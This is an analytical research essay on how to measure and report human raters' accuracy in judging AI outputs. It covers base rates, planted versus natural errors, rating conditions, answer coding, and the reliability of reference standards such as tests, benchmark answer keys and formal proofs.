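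Such a shift can make the recomputed gap wrong. Suppose the raters with an FA of 0.5 and an FR of 0.2 move to a sample that is 90% correct and become more lenient because faults are now rare. FA might rise to 0.67 and FR fall to 0.10. In the standard model of such decisions, this requires no change in their ability to tell good outputs from bad. The gap would be −0.02, while the formula with the old rates gives −0.13.

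Similar shifts occur in data labelling. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers wanted labels for the rest. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled in every condition. When they also made up 20% of the feedback images, people missed roughly 35–40% of them and raised false alarms on 10–15% of healthy cells. When they made up 50% of the feedback images, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. A study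 of AI outputs should therefore report the base rate among its practice and feedback items as well as among the outputs it scores.

But people sometimes do worse on the more common kind of item, the opposite of what happens in most search experiments. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. All three groups saw images from the same two pools, but smooth galaxies made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the sample. People classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time in the 90% group, 72% in the 50% group and 79% in the 10% group, though the last two figures do not differ significantly.

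Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a rough balance and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more often wrong, although this analysis was exploratory. If raters of AI outputs behave like this, they will reject more correct outputs as models improve, and FA may fall.

People's beliefs about the base rate might explain much of the difference. The galaxy classifiers received no feedback, and their instructions were the same in all three groups. The students who looked for cancerous cells received no feedback during the main task either, but the researchers told them the proportion before each block. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on driving hazards and blood cells in which the usual effect disappeared without feedback. A rater study should therefore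 report what raters knew, or could have worked out, about how many outputs were correct.

There is less evidence on AI outputs. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people searched for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI system drew a box around its suggestion. The T was present in 60% of images throughout, while the system's accuracy varied from 50% to 95%. People were less likely to notice the system's errors when it was very accurate, even though they received no feedback.

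Participants' beliefs about a system's accuracy also matter, so the same share of AI errors can produce a different FA if researchers describe the system differently. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them the verdict of an AI model that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers described its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. People did much worse when the AI was wrong. Their odds of answering correctly were then about 0.14 times what they were when the AI was right if the stated accuracy was 95%, and about 0.24 times if it was 70%.

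In both experiments, people answered the question themselves while seeing the AI's suggestion, which differs slightly from judging a finished answer or program. No experiment appears to have varied the base rate among a language model's outputs while drawing them from the same pools.

### Four ways to choose the outputs

A random sample of the outputs a model produced for its users gives a base rate, an FA and an FR that apply to that use. If the model is usually right, the sample has to be large to contain enough errors to estimate FA. At 95% accuracy, 500 outputs contain only about 25 errors.

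A balanced sample of the same size contains 250 errors. If the team chose at random among the correct outputs and among the incorrect ones, FA and FR need no reweighting, and readers can insert the natural base rate into the formula. If the team also favoured difficult outputs, FA and FR need reweighting. Balancing may also change the raters' behaviour, because half the outputs they judge are incorrect.

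Some teams send people only the cases on which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 such items. The AI had answered 46 of them correctly, a base rate of 38%. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. The low base rate alone can produce a large gap. For raters with an FA of 0.5 and an FR of 0.2, the gap would be 0.24 on these items and 0.01 on a sample that is 70% correct. FA and FR may also differ on these items, because correct answers to hard items can look wrong.

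Software that selects cases can change the mix of classes without anyone intending it. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods for passing a model's uncertain cases to a person. When the methods passed on 10% of a set of chest X-rays, they passed on 38% to 48% of all the images from the rarer class.

Choosing hard tasks is another way to collect enough errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduces ReaLMistake, a dataset of real mistakes that strong models made on difficult tasks. These tasks may not resemble what users ask for.

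Researchers can also plant errors in outputs. They then know where the errors are and can choose how many there are, but the errors may be unlike those that models make. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that paid programmers had inserted into code written by ChatGPT with real bugs that a rater had already noticed in such code. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and on average more severe.

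This doesn't show that planted errors are harder to find in general. McAleese and colleagues asked the programmers to check that an AI critic sometimes missed each bug they inserted, which made those bugs subtler. The real bugs were relatively easy to find because they were limited to ones a person had already found.

Such a sample omits natural errors that nobody has noticed. McAleese and colleagues had an AI critic check answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic raised a problem, reviewers who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without such comments, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. FA measured on errors that raters have reported may therefore be far lower than FA on errors in general.

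### Planted errors in EduPanel

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in the scores of an AI system of the same name that evaluates teaching videos. The system scores a video from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing, with a particular learner in mind. The researchers moved some of these scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on 10 criteria by themselves, then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some scores had been altered.

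| | Altered scores | Unaltered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the experts | 34 | 86 |
| Left out of the analysis | 8 (experts' consensus unclear, or checking needed outside knowledge) | 6 (more than one point from the reference) |
| Analysed | 26 | 80 |
| Experts' ratings (12 per score) | 312 | 960 |

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors (an FA of 56%) and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores (the FR). They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

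The planted errors change the sign of the gap. In the analysed scores, which include those errors, the base rate is 80/106, or 75%, which gives a gap of about +6 points, so the experts would seem too trusting. Before the researchers altered anything, 92% of the AI's scores were within a point of the reference. At that base rate, the same FA and FR give a gap of about −5 points, and the experts would seem too suspicious.

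Experts may not catch 44% of natural errors, because the researchers left out planted errors that needed outside knowledge to check, and real errors can be of that kind. For example, one of the videos places the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this when they scored it alone, although the AI detected the error. If the AI had made such a mistake, the experts would probably have missed it.

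Most of the planted errors also made the AI's scores too harsh (17 of 26, with the other 9 too generous), while its original scores tended to be too generous. Experts caught 51% of the generous errors and 40% of the harsh ones, so the planted mix may make them look worse than they would on natural errors. The size of the planted errors probably makes them look better, because each was at least two points, while the AI's original scores were on average 0.55 points from the reference.

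Even an error of the right size and direction can be artificial. If someone changes a score but not the written reasons for it, the mismatch may reveal the error. Altering more than a quarter of the scores may also have made the experts more suspicious than they would be of a system that is rarely wrong.

The reference scores came from one researcher who had seen the AI's comments. This matters less for the planted errors, because the experts' ratings separated them from correct scores about equally well under four other references built from the experts' blind scores.

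The six unaltered scores that the analysis left out are the study's only clear natural errors. Dong and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so anyone could calculate how often the experts rejected these six. Six scores are too few for a reliable estimate, but a very different rate would be a warning. Future studies could include more natural errors and report FA for them separately.

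### What the sampling item should ask for

The flow diagram for outputs, adapted from STARD, should start with the sampling frame and end with the two-by-two table. The text of the item could ask authors to state:

- where the prompts came from and when, and whether real users wrote them;
- the exact version and settings of the model, and how many outputs it produced per prompt;
- the rule for choosing outputs from the sampling frame, including any selection by correctness, difficulty or the model's confidence;
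- who planted any errors, how they did it and which ones they discarded, with separate results for planted and natural errors;
- how many outputs they excluded before and after rating, and why;
- the base rate in the sampling frame, if known, and in the rated sample, with any weights used to get from one to the other;
- what raters knew about the base rate, and the base rate among practice and feedback items.

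Authors who can sort errors by how hard they are to spot should also report FA for each group. Readers could then adjust for a different mix of errors as well as a different base rate.

EduPanel's report already contains most of the counts for such a diagram. It also describes an earlier step in which the researchers cut 24 criteria to 10, dropping several because the AI gave nearly every video top marks on them in a pilot. This may have changed both the base rate and the difficulty of the remaining criteria. In Wen and colleagues' study, a diagram would have shown that FA covered only questions both models got wrong, and where the reweighting was applied.

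### Is a common base rate enough?

Journals or conferences could ask every team to recompute its gap for a sample that is half correct. An experiment modelled on the galaxy study could test whether this recomputation is adequate. Researchers would need a trustworthy reference standard to sort one model's natural outputs into two large pools, one correct and one incorrect. They would draw random samples from these pools that are 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% correct, randomly assign raters to them, and keep the instructions, pay and time limit the same. They would tell half of the raters in each group the true base rate.

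The test is whether FA and FR from the half-correct sample predict the gaps in the other groups. If the predictions are within about three points, papers need only report FA, FR and the base rate. If they are clearly wrong, a study should use a base rate close to the one raters meet in practice, or measure FA and FR at more than one base rate. If they are wrong only when raters know the base rate, a checklist could treat that knowledge as a test condition, like a time limit.

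The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a rise in FA from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes about 390 verdicts on incorrect outputs in each group, even if all verdicts are independent. At a base rate of 90%, a rater who judges 100 outputs sees only 10 incorrect ones, so a group at that base rate would need at least 39 raters. It would probably need many more, because verdicts from the same rater tend to be correlated.

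The same raters should also judge outputs from a second model at the same base rate. If FA differs between the two models, one model's errors are harder to spot, and standardising the base rate cannot make the results equivalent. A developer would want to know about that difference, but a single standardised gap could hide it if FR also differed.

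## Who rates, for how long, with what help, and how answers are coded

The same pool of people can judge the same outputs with quite different accuracy from one round to the next. When Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences without AI help, individuals were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last. This suggests that papers need to describe the rating conditions as well as the raters. Which conditions to report is less clear, because some that researchers expected to matter have made little difference.

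### Three rounds of fact-checking

The sentences came from replies that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, researched each sentence online and judged whether it was accurate. The team had screened the pool for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. Everyone had an hour to take a short tutorial, pass a comprehension quiz, and then rate as many sentences as they could in the remaining time.

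An AI rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could also search the web and was right 87.7% of the time. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. When the team used the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%.

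In the second round, nine groups had some form of AI help and one group had none, with about 72 people per group. The third round tested the three most promising forms of help again, alongside a new unaided group.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without help, all sentences | 75.1% | not tested | 82.7% |
| Individuals without help, 280 hard sentences | not given | 67.3% | 74.1% |
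| With search results and selected quotations, 280 hard sentences | not tested | 73.3% | no significant difference from unaided |
| With the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence as well, 280 hard sentences | not tested | no significant difference from unaided | 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided |
| Ratings per hour, averaged over all groups | 25.2 | 14.2 | 13.0 |

The second-round averages combine large effects in opposite directions. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, but not its confidence, were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, against 71.3% for people without help. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 61.5% without help. On these figures, this help improves accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 53% of the sentences. Quotations without a verdict raised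 accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong (64.0%).

A study of AI help should therefore state how often the help was right and report accuracy separately for right and wrong help. It should also describe exactly what raters saw, since "AI assistance" could mean any of these nine displays. People who saw one of them, a debate between two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts, scored 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found no overall gain from showing people opposing arguments instead of letting them consult a model freely.

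### Did practice make the help useless?

Jain and colleagues conclude that help that works for beginners can stop working, or do harm, as raters improve. This fits their results, in which people without help reached 74.1% in the third round, slightly more than people with quotations reached in the second. The quotations may have been as good as before, but raters could now find similar evidence themselves.

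The benefit that disappeared in the third round may also have been partly luck. Of the nine forms of help, only the quotations significantly beat working alone (p = .023), and the team mentions no correction for testing so many. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one looked significantly better.

The rise in unaided accuracy is also hard to attribute to practice alone. Raters averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first round and 4.6 in the third. Three of the four third-round groups had AI help, which had slowed raters in the second round, so the unaided group's pace is unclear. Some raters had also gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks, and less able raters may have been more likely to leave.

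Practice can make a comparison misleading if the groups worked at different times. The study's best overall result, 91.3%, came from combining the AI's verdicts with those of people who had quotations. The team compares this with the 89.3% for unaided people in the first round. But the people with quotations worked later, and many could have taken part before. When both groups worked in the third round, the figures were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. A paper should report the dates each group worked and how many similar tasks its members had already done.

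Readers can't judge how carefully people worked from the number of tasks they had done before. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Fatigue can also offset the benefits of practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels that developers train on. Readers can look for such changes themselves if a released data file records the order of each rater's verdicts.

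### One rater or a majority

In Jain and colleagues' first round, a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people were each right 75.1% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that some sentences misled most of their raters.

The appendix gives the first-round majority-vote score as 84.7% instead of 80.6% and doesn't explain the difference. This might be because the team cut the number of ratings per sentence for some comparisons. The third-round score was 85.8%, so the improvement was either 5.2 points or 1.1. Researchers who report a majority-vote score should also give the number of votes counted per output and, if they collected more, the rule for choosing which to count.

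### From seven possible answers to right or wrong

Jain and colleagues let raters call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that it didn't need checking. Raters could also choose "can't confidently assess" or skip the sentence. In the analysis, the researchers counted all of the first five answers except "accurate" as "inaccurate". They always counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. They do not state separately how they treated skipped sentences.

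An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose raters give these verdicts on 100 outputs:

| | Approve | Reject | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct outputs | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 incorrect outputs | 10 | 22 | 8 |

The answers stay the same, but the results depend on what the team does with the 14 unsure ones:

| Treatment of "not sure" | Accuracy | FA | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
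| Always wrong (Jain and colleagues' rule) | 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Rejection (Wen and colleagues' rule) | 78% | 25% | 20% |
| Approval | 76% | 45% | 10% |
| Left out | 81% | 31% | 11% |

Accuracy varies by 11 points and FA by 20. Always counting unsure answers as wrong also means that an unsure answer is treated as an approval when the output is incorrect and as a rejection when it is correct, so readers can't get the approval rate from the two-by-two table. A third column for unsure answers would avoid this and let readers apply whichever coding rule they prefer.

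Jain and colleagues' article gives two conflicting rules for scoring the answer "doesn't need checking". In the main text, it counts as "inaccurate", so it is scored as right for an inaccurate sentence, but in the appendix it is always scored as wrong. If raters chose this answer often, the two rules could give noticeably different results.

Ties counted as "inaccurate", which lowers FA and raises FR. If votes tie on 10 of 100 sentences and 8 of those 10 are accurate, this rule gets 2 of them right, while the opposite rule would get 8, a difference of six points in overall accuracy. The result can also depend on whether the team combines categories before or after finding the most common answer. Suppose two people call a sentence accurate, and one person each calls it inaccurate, unsupported and disputed. "Accurate" is the most common answer, but "inaccurate" wins by three votes to two if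 the team first combines the other three categories. Jain and colleagues seem to have combined the categories first, though they don't state the order explicitly.

They also kept only the first 28 ratings from each person in the first and third rounds, and the first 42 in the second, so that fast workers would not dominate the results. In the first round, people rated 42 sentences on average, so the team collected about 20,000 ratings and analysed about 10,500. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the 75.1% reflects only people's early ratings. If raters improve with practice, the discarded ratings may have been more accurate.

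Neither the article nor its appendix gives FA, FR or the base rate. The results for right and wrong AI verdicts can't replace them, because an AI verdict can be wrong about an accurate sentence or an inaccurate one. If 80% of the sentences were accurate, someone who approved everything without reading would have beaten the first-round raters' accuracy of 75.1%, and that accuracy would be compatible with any FA from 0% to 100%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the raters were too trusting or too strict, even though the team must have had the counts.

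### What "expert" should mean

In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists were right only 60.8% of the time on 143 claims with known answers, although the conditions seemed to favor accuracy. The specialists were doctoral students who had published in their field, and they checked long research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the students' own questions. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about and knew that full pay depended on passing hidden checks.

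This doesn't show that specialists are worse than the Prolific raters, who scored 75.1%. The specialists' reports were much more technical, and the team had made 120 of the 143 claims false. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the other 23 claims were all true, the specialists' FA was between 28% and 47%. The study had no group of laypeople judging the same claims.

A small mismatch in expertise can also matter. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was often slower and made more errors on a report about systems that retrieve documents before answering, and the reverse was also true. Senior researchers often noticed fewer fine details than current students. "PhD-level annotators" is therefore too vague a description. A paper should report how closely the raters' own work matches the subject of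 the outputs, and preferably how they did on a test of the same skill.

After the first round, the specialists reviewed verdicts and reasons from three successively stronger AI systems, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from having more time and seeing the same claims repeatedly. A group that reviewed its own verdicts three times without AI help would have shown how much.

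*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) compared contractors with experts on four tasks and concluded that carefully selected contractors with enough training can match experts. Average accuracy varied widely by task, from about 52% on scoring essays to 84% on reading comprehension.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show why expertise matters for some errors and hardly at all for others. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. One figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% judged it correctly. A test of general care would probably not predict who would judge that figure correctly.

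Excluding raters after the work has begun can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters' verdicts are not necessarily more correct, since a person can be consistently wrong. Authors should report results with and without the excluded raters.

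### Time allowed and time used

There is little direct evidence on how time limits affect judgements of AI outputs. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time evaluated relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than people in a hurry, but this skill is only related to deciding whether an AI's answer is correct. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), raising the limit from 60 to 90 seconds for half of the examples increased accuracy very slightly.

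A cleaner test would give the same outputs to raters randomly assigned to different time limits, such as two, five or fifteen minutes per output. Each person should judge an output only once, because someone who sees it again under a longer limit has already formed an opinion. If FA falls steeply between two and five minutes but hardly at all after that, a study with a two-minute limit mainly measures how people judge in a hurry.

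Even the words "20-minute limit" can be ambiguous. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers' tasks came with a request to try not to spend more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, and *Remote Labor Index* (2025) similarly asked evaluators to stay within 20 or 30 minutes. Other researchers enforce a cut-off, and then it matters what happens to unfinished work:

- In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), raters had 45 seconds to judge a maths solution and had to guess if they were running out of time.
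- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to check whether a court case met a list of requirements. The website automatically marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

The first rule adds random errors of both kinds. The second counts a timeout as approval, so careful people who run out of time look lenient. A report should give the number of expired verdicts and, if possible, the results without them.

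The time people spend checking can change even when the time limit does not. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a model's response, but 55.0 seconds when the model had first asked them clarifying questions. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts in an answer cut checking time by nearly a quarter. Longer checking is not reliably more accurate, however. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between people, they found that slower raters were somewhat more accurate, though these raters also rejected more correct figures.

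### Pay, extra work and what raters believe

Bonuses have made little overall difference. Beck and colleagues offered half of their raters a chance of a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which had no meaningful effect. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy without AI help was 68.9% with this offer and 67.3% without it, a difference well within chance. On sentences the AI had misjudged, unaided accuracy was 67.1% with the offer and 61.4% without it, a barely significant difference. Perhaps most raters were already trying, or could not do better by trying harder.

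Requiring corrections had a clearer effect. Beck and colleagues required half of their raters to enter the right figure in a text box whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. These raters accepted more wrong figures (higher FA) and rejected fewer right ones (lower FR). Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the team's regression model. Researchers should therefore include the answer form in their reports, or at least say whether one verdict took more work than another.

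In that study, raters' opinions of AI mattered more than their demographics. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A few standard questions would let other teams check whether their raters were unusually trusting.

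How researchers describe a model can also shape people's opinion of it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models. Some saw a page describing a better model from the same family, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and others saw a page describing a weaker one. Before they started, those who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected the weaker one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The description had no effect on the quality of what people produced with the model.

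These ratings are impressions, not judgments of whether an answer is correct. But in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people did worse on the AI's errors when they believed it was very accurate, which suggests that expectations can shift judgments of correctness too. Two teams' FA figures may differ only because one introduced the model as state of the art and the other described it as experimental. Reports should quote the description given to raters word for word. Hiding the model's name is useful for comparing two models, but raters may still have strong expectations of AI in general.

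### What to ask authors for

| Item | What authors would state |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and exclusion | Where and when they found the raters; how many started, how many they removed and by what rule; the results with and without those people |
| Tested skill | Scores on a qualifying test or hidden checks; for experts, how closely their field matches the outputs |
| Training and prior tasks | The tutorial, practice items and feedback; how many similar tasks raters had done before, including for other teams |
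| Pay | Hourly or per-verdict pay, and the exact condition for any bonus |
| Time | The limit per output, whether it was enforced and what happened when it expired; the median and spread of time used |
| Tools and AI help | What raters could consult and exactly what the AI showed them; how often the help was right, with separate results for right and wrong help |
| Blinding and framing | Whether raters knew which model wrote the output, and the exact words that described it |
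| Answer form and cut-off | Every available answer, any extra work attached to one of them, and which answers count as approval |
| Unsure, skipped and expired answers | The number of each for correct and incorrect outputs, and how the analysis treated them |
| Combining verdicts | Votes per output, the rule for ties, the order of the steps, and any cap on ratings per person |

Much of this can go in an appendix with screenshots and the full instructions. If space in the main text is short, the coding rules, prior tasks and AI help should get priority. Pay can go in the appendix because the evidence that small bonuses matter is weak.

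## How correctness is verified

FA and FR depend on who decides which outputs are correct, as well as on the raters. Wen and colleagues call those decisions "gold labels", and Jain and colleagues call theirs "golden". Medical researchers use "gold" more strictly. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve "gold standard" for a test that is never wrong, with a sensitivity and specificity of 100%.

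Few studies of AI outputs have a gold standard in this sense. Whether a paper may use the term "ground truth" depends on what its raters were asked. Running a program on the 34 or so tests that come with an APPS problem shows whether it passes those tests. But Wen and colleagues asked raters whether the program was correct, and a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. "Ground truth" is reasonable for a question such as whether a multiplication is right. For most other questions, authors should call their procedure a reference standard and estimate how often it errs and in which direction.

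### Automated tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, in which a model's patch has to pass hidden tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed, using a language model to search for inputs on which they behaved differently from the human programmers' fix. The model's patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the problems, but passed both the tests and the audit on only 58.2%. The paper describes the 26.8-point difference as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 problems. Of the 425 passing patches, 134 (about 32%) failed the audit. Some of the 134 may be acceptable alternatives, because a problem description can allow more than one fix.

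Tests can also reject good programs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of 138 problems in the same benchmark had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before its release. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had not asked for. OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

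OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check classified 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, while a separate group of software engineers classified 34.1% as broken.

Weak tests can pass a faulty program, and the study then records a false rejection for a rater who notices the bug. Overly strict tests can fail a sound program, in which case the study records a false acceptance for a rater who rightly approves it.

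Adding harder tests catches more incorrect programs but can also cause more correct ones to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its makers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems could be passed only by matching particular behaviour of the official fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. A team that strengthens its tests should therefore try them on several correct programs written in different ways.

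### People as the reference

The answers in QuALITY come from three to five readers who had no time limit. Extra time helps readers catch details they would miss in a hurry, but it doesn't help when careful readers misunderstand a passage in the same way. A study that uses such a panel should report how often its members all agreed, and preferably give FA separately for those cases.

Jain and colleagues had three people trained in fact-checking judge each sentence, and used the majority's judgment as the label. They discarded any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them "very accurate", but gave no error rate. If each fact-checker were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, but only if their mistakes were independent.

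The team drew the people who wrote the AI rater's training examples from a different pool than the fact-checkers who supplied the labels, a precaution worth copying. With a single pool, the AI might have learned the fact-checkers' mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them.

### Answer keys

Several teams re-examined benchmark answer keys in 2026, though researchers often treat these keys as settled. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models review Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic fields. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the key, a sign that the key is wrong.

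*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a simpler signal for cybersecurity questions, which required at least half of the models to choose the same unofficial answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers medical questions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) includes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Audit | What the team re-checked | What it found |
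|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound as published, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| Land and Bikel | About 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks, 874 of them flagged as suspicious | 81% of flagged questions mislabelled or without one best answer, against 3% of the others |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | About 1,000 suspicious questions | 23.8% mislabelled; the key was right for 65.4% |
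| *From Small to Large* | 612 questions, mostly ones on which leading models disagreed or every model failed | 125 faulty (20%) |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | Pairs of replies in the test set | 191, 118 or 38 wrong labels, depending on whether one, two or three AI models had to confirm the error |

Most of these percentages describe suspicious questions, not whole benchmarks, and the difference can be large. In Land and Bikel's study, 81% of the flagged questions were doubtful, compared with 3% of the rest. Few questions were flagged, so these rates come to about 700 and 550 questions, which together make up 6–7% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because a language model made the final judgement on each question and the team assumed that one benchmark's key was entirely correct.

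In Zhai and colleagues' figures, a revision could correct the question, the worked solution or the final answer, so the original key did not necessarily have 1,143 wrong answers.

Re-checking can introduce new mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) mentions an expert who was correcting MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one. Errors also spread because new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones. Land and Bikel traced some of the mistakes they found to datasets that later benchmarks had reused unchanged. A rater study that borrows an answer key should therefore name the exact version and report whether anyone has re-checked it.

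### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a mathematical proof. This check is about as reliable as any reference gets, but it applies only to the statement as written in Lean. If that statement differs from the original problem, a proof can pass the check without solving the problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such differences in five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. It also certified the fault in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The same fault may appear several times in these counts, because some collections are copies of others.

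Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a translator who forgets this can change the meaning of a problem. Others are omissions. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

In software, the statement to prove is a specification of what the program should do. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, 56% passed Ma and colleagues' audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, so a program could satisfy the specification and still get the rest wrong.

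A study that uses proofs as its reference should report who compared the formal statement with the original problem. The checker can also have bugs, such as one that Lean's developers fixed in July (Lean, 2026), but mistranslated statements are probably more common.

### What a flawed reference does to the results

Suppose raters judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. They accept 90 of the correct outputs and 20 of the incorrect ones, so FR is 10% and FA is 20%. Now suppose the reference wrongly marks 10 of the correct outputs as incorrect, independently of the raters' own mistakes. The raters will have accepted 9 of those 10. The study therefore counts 110 incorrect outputs, of which raters accepted 29, and reports an FA of 26%.

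Raters approved 110 of the 200 outputs, or 55%. Only 100, or 50%, were correct, but the study reports 45%, so the reported gap between approval and correctness is also too large, at 10 points instead of 5.

The effect on accuracy reverses if the reference and the raters make the same mistakes:

| The reference's mistakes | Apparent FA | Apparent FR | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 85% |
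| Fails 10 correct outputs, independently of the raters | 26% | 10% | 81% |
| Fails the same 10 correct outputs that raters rejected | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| Passes 10 incorrect outputs, independently of the raters | 20% | 16% | 82% |
| Passes 10 of the 20 incorrect outputs that raters accepted | 11% | 9% | 90% |

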